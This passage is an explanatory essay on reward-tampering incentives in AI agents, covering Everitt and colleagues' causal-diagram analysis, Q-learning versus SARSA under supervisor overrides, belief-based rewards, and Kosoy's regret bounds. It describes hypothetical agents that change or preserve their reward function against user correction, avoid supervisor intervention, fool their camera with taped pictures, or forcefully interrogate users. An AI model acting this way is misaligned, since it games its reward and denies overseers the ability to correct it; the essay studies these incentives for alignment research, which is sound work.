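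How this agent responds to correction depends on what it assumes about its own later behaviour. One version predicts that after visiting the user it would gather the diamond, which scores −1 under its present settings, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The other version plans as if it would follow its present settings forever, so it gives the first two plans the same score and has no reason to avoid the user. If its route takes it past the user, the settings change and it gathers the diamond. In the paper's grid, this version does what the user intended.

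Everitt and colleagues derive these incentives from causal diagrams, making up to three assumptions about the reward function. The first is that it is private, meaning that it affects the environment only through the agent's actions. The second is that it is uninformative, meaning that it gives no information about how the environment will change. The third is that it is state-based, meaning that rewards depend on the environment's state and not on later versions of the reward function.

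| Agent | Possible incentive | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes received reward | change the reward function | none |
| Uses present function, foresees changes | preserve the reward function | all three |
| Uses present function, ignores changes | none | private and state-based |
| Learns the intended reward from user feedback | make the feedback more informative | all three, applied to the feedback |

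The table lists possible incentives, since the diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. If the assumptions fail, other incentives can appear. For example, if other agents can read an agent's reward function, the agent may change that function to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that learns from feedback may also seek information in harmful ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the user.

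The paper compares two model-based agents, not a planner with a model-free learner. In its pseudocode, the standard agent predicts the rewards that would follow from every possible policy and picks the policy with the highest total. AIXI does much the same, because rewards are part of the percepts it predicts, and MuZero learns to predict the rewards it receives. Having a model doesn't remove the incentive to tamper, and it could let an agent discover a way to tamper without trying it first.

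An agent doesn't need a transition model to score with its present reward function. A Q-learner with a replay buffer could use the present function to recalculate the rewards of all its stored transitions before learning from them. If it had once switched the diamond setting and then gathered the diamond, the recalculated reward would no longer depend on the switch.

Everitt and colleagues also suggest that two model-free algorithms may differ in whether they take later changes into account. Unlike Q-learning, SARSA updates its Q-values with the action the agent takes next, even if a better one is available. Suppose the factory agent runs a good machine, which wears down, and a supervisor then overrides the agent and runs the worn machine. Q-learning updates the value of the first run with a target of 6 + 0.8 × 15 = 18, as if the agent were free to repair the machine, while SARSA uses 6 +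 0.8 × 14 = 17.2. Repeated overrides would give a SARSA agent, but not a Q-learning agent, a reason to avoid situations in which the supervisor intervenes.

Under the usual definitions, we cannot infer from an agent's type whether it has an incentive to tamper, because some model-based and some model-free agents have the incentive and others do not. The inference would hold only if "model-based" meant that the agent scores predicted states with its current reward function, a definition that excludes AIXI and MuZero.

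A model matters more when the agent can falsify the reward function's input. In another version of the example, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, but all the pictures fall off if it tries to add a fifth. Scoring these images with the current reward function doesn't help, because the images are false. Bill Hibbard proposed calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the environment instead. Because the pictures can fall off, keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict later images.

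This solution needs a predictive model, and the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. A model that predicts only rewards may not be enough. If a picture of a diamond and a real diamond have always earned the same reward, a value-equivalent model can represent them identically. A designer can avoid the need for a model by basing the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable reward function of this kind exists if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. However, their construction rewards only that policy, and a designer who knew the policy could program it directly.

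### Judging agents by guarantees

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, doubts that the division matters much in itself. Abram Demski had argued in an Alignment Forum post that predicting the world seems to be a significant part of intelligence, and that a theory should be able to explain why. A model-free learner that judges strategies only by their rewards might still find a strategy that makes predictions internally, but Demski found this explanation unsatisfying. If an agent handles a situation well on its first attempt, he would expect it to have learned from observation beforehand.

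Kosoy replied that she prefers to ask what conditions an algorithm satisfies instead of what happens inside it. She argued that we can only speculate about how intelligent agents work, but we should be able to say what an intelligent agent is. Her usual condition is a regret bound, a limit on how much reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she describes extending such bounds to agents that consider a set of probability distributions and maximize the expected reward under the worst one. If a button pays 1 with a probability somewhere between 30% and 80%, such an agent values it at 0.3 and prefers a guaranteed 0.5.

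Kosoy proves her regret bounds with posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, the model-based method that one variant of AIXI uses to explore. Prediction therefore helps to prove the guarantee, even though a regret bound is stated only in terms of rewards and might seem to favour model-free learning. She acknowledges that a notion of "model" also enters through the definition of Bayesian regret, which averages over a prior distribution of environments.

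Regret bounds have proved useful for comparing model-based and model-free agents, as with MVP and optimistic Q-learning, and they don't change when someone redefines "model-free". The two tic-tac-toe players have the same regret under the original rules. A bound that also covered the changed rules would distinguish them without reference to their algorithms.

What a regret bound shows about tampering depends on which reward it refers to. In the example with rocks and diamonds, the agent that changes its settings receives a reward of 3, the most possible, and has no regret. The agent that visits the user and gathers the diamond receives 1 and has a regret of 2. A useful guarantee would have to concern the *intended* reward, which the agent doesn't observe directly. Kosoy has studied agents that do not always observe their reward, so her approach doesn't rule out such a guarantee.

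Intent is harder to express as a guarantee. The factory agents trained by the owner and by the repair company have the same policy and therefore the same regret under any reward function. A court that wanted to know why they repair worn machines would still have to look at how each was trained.
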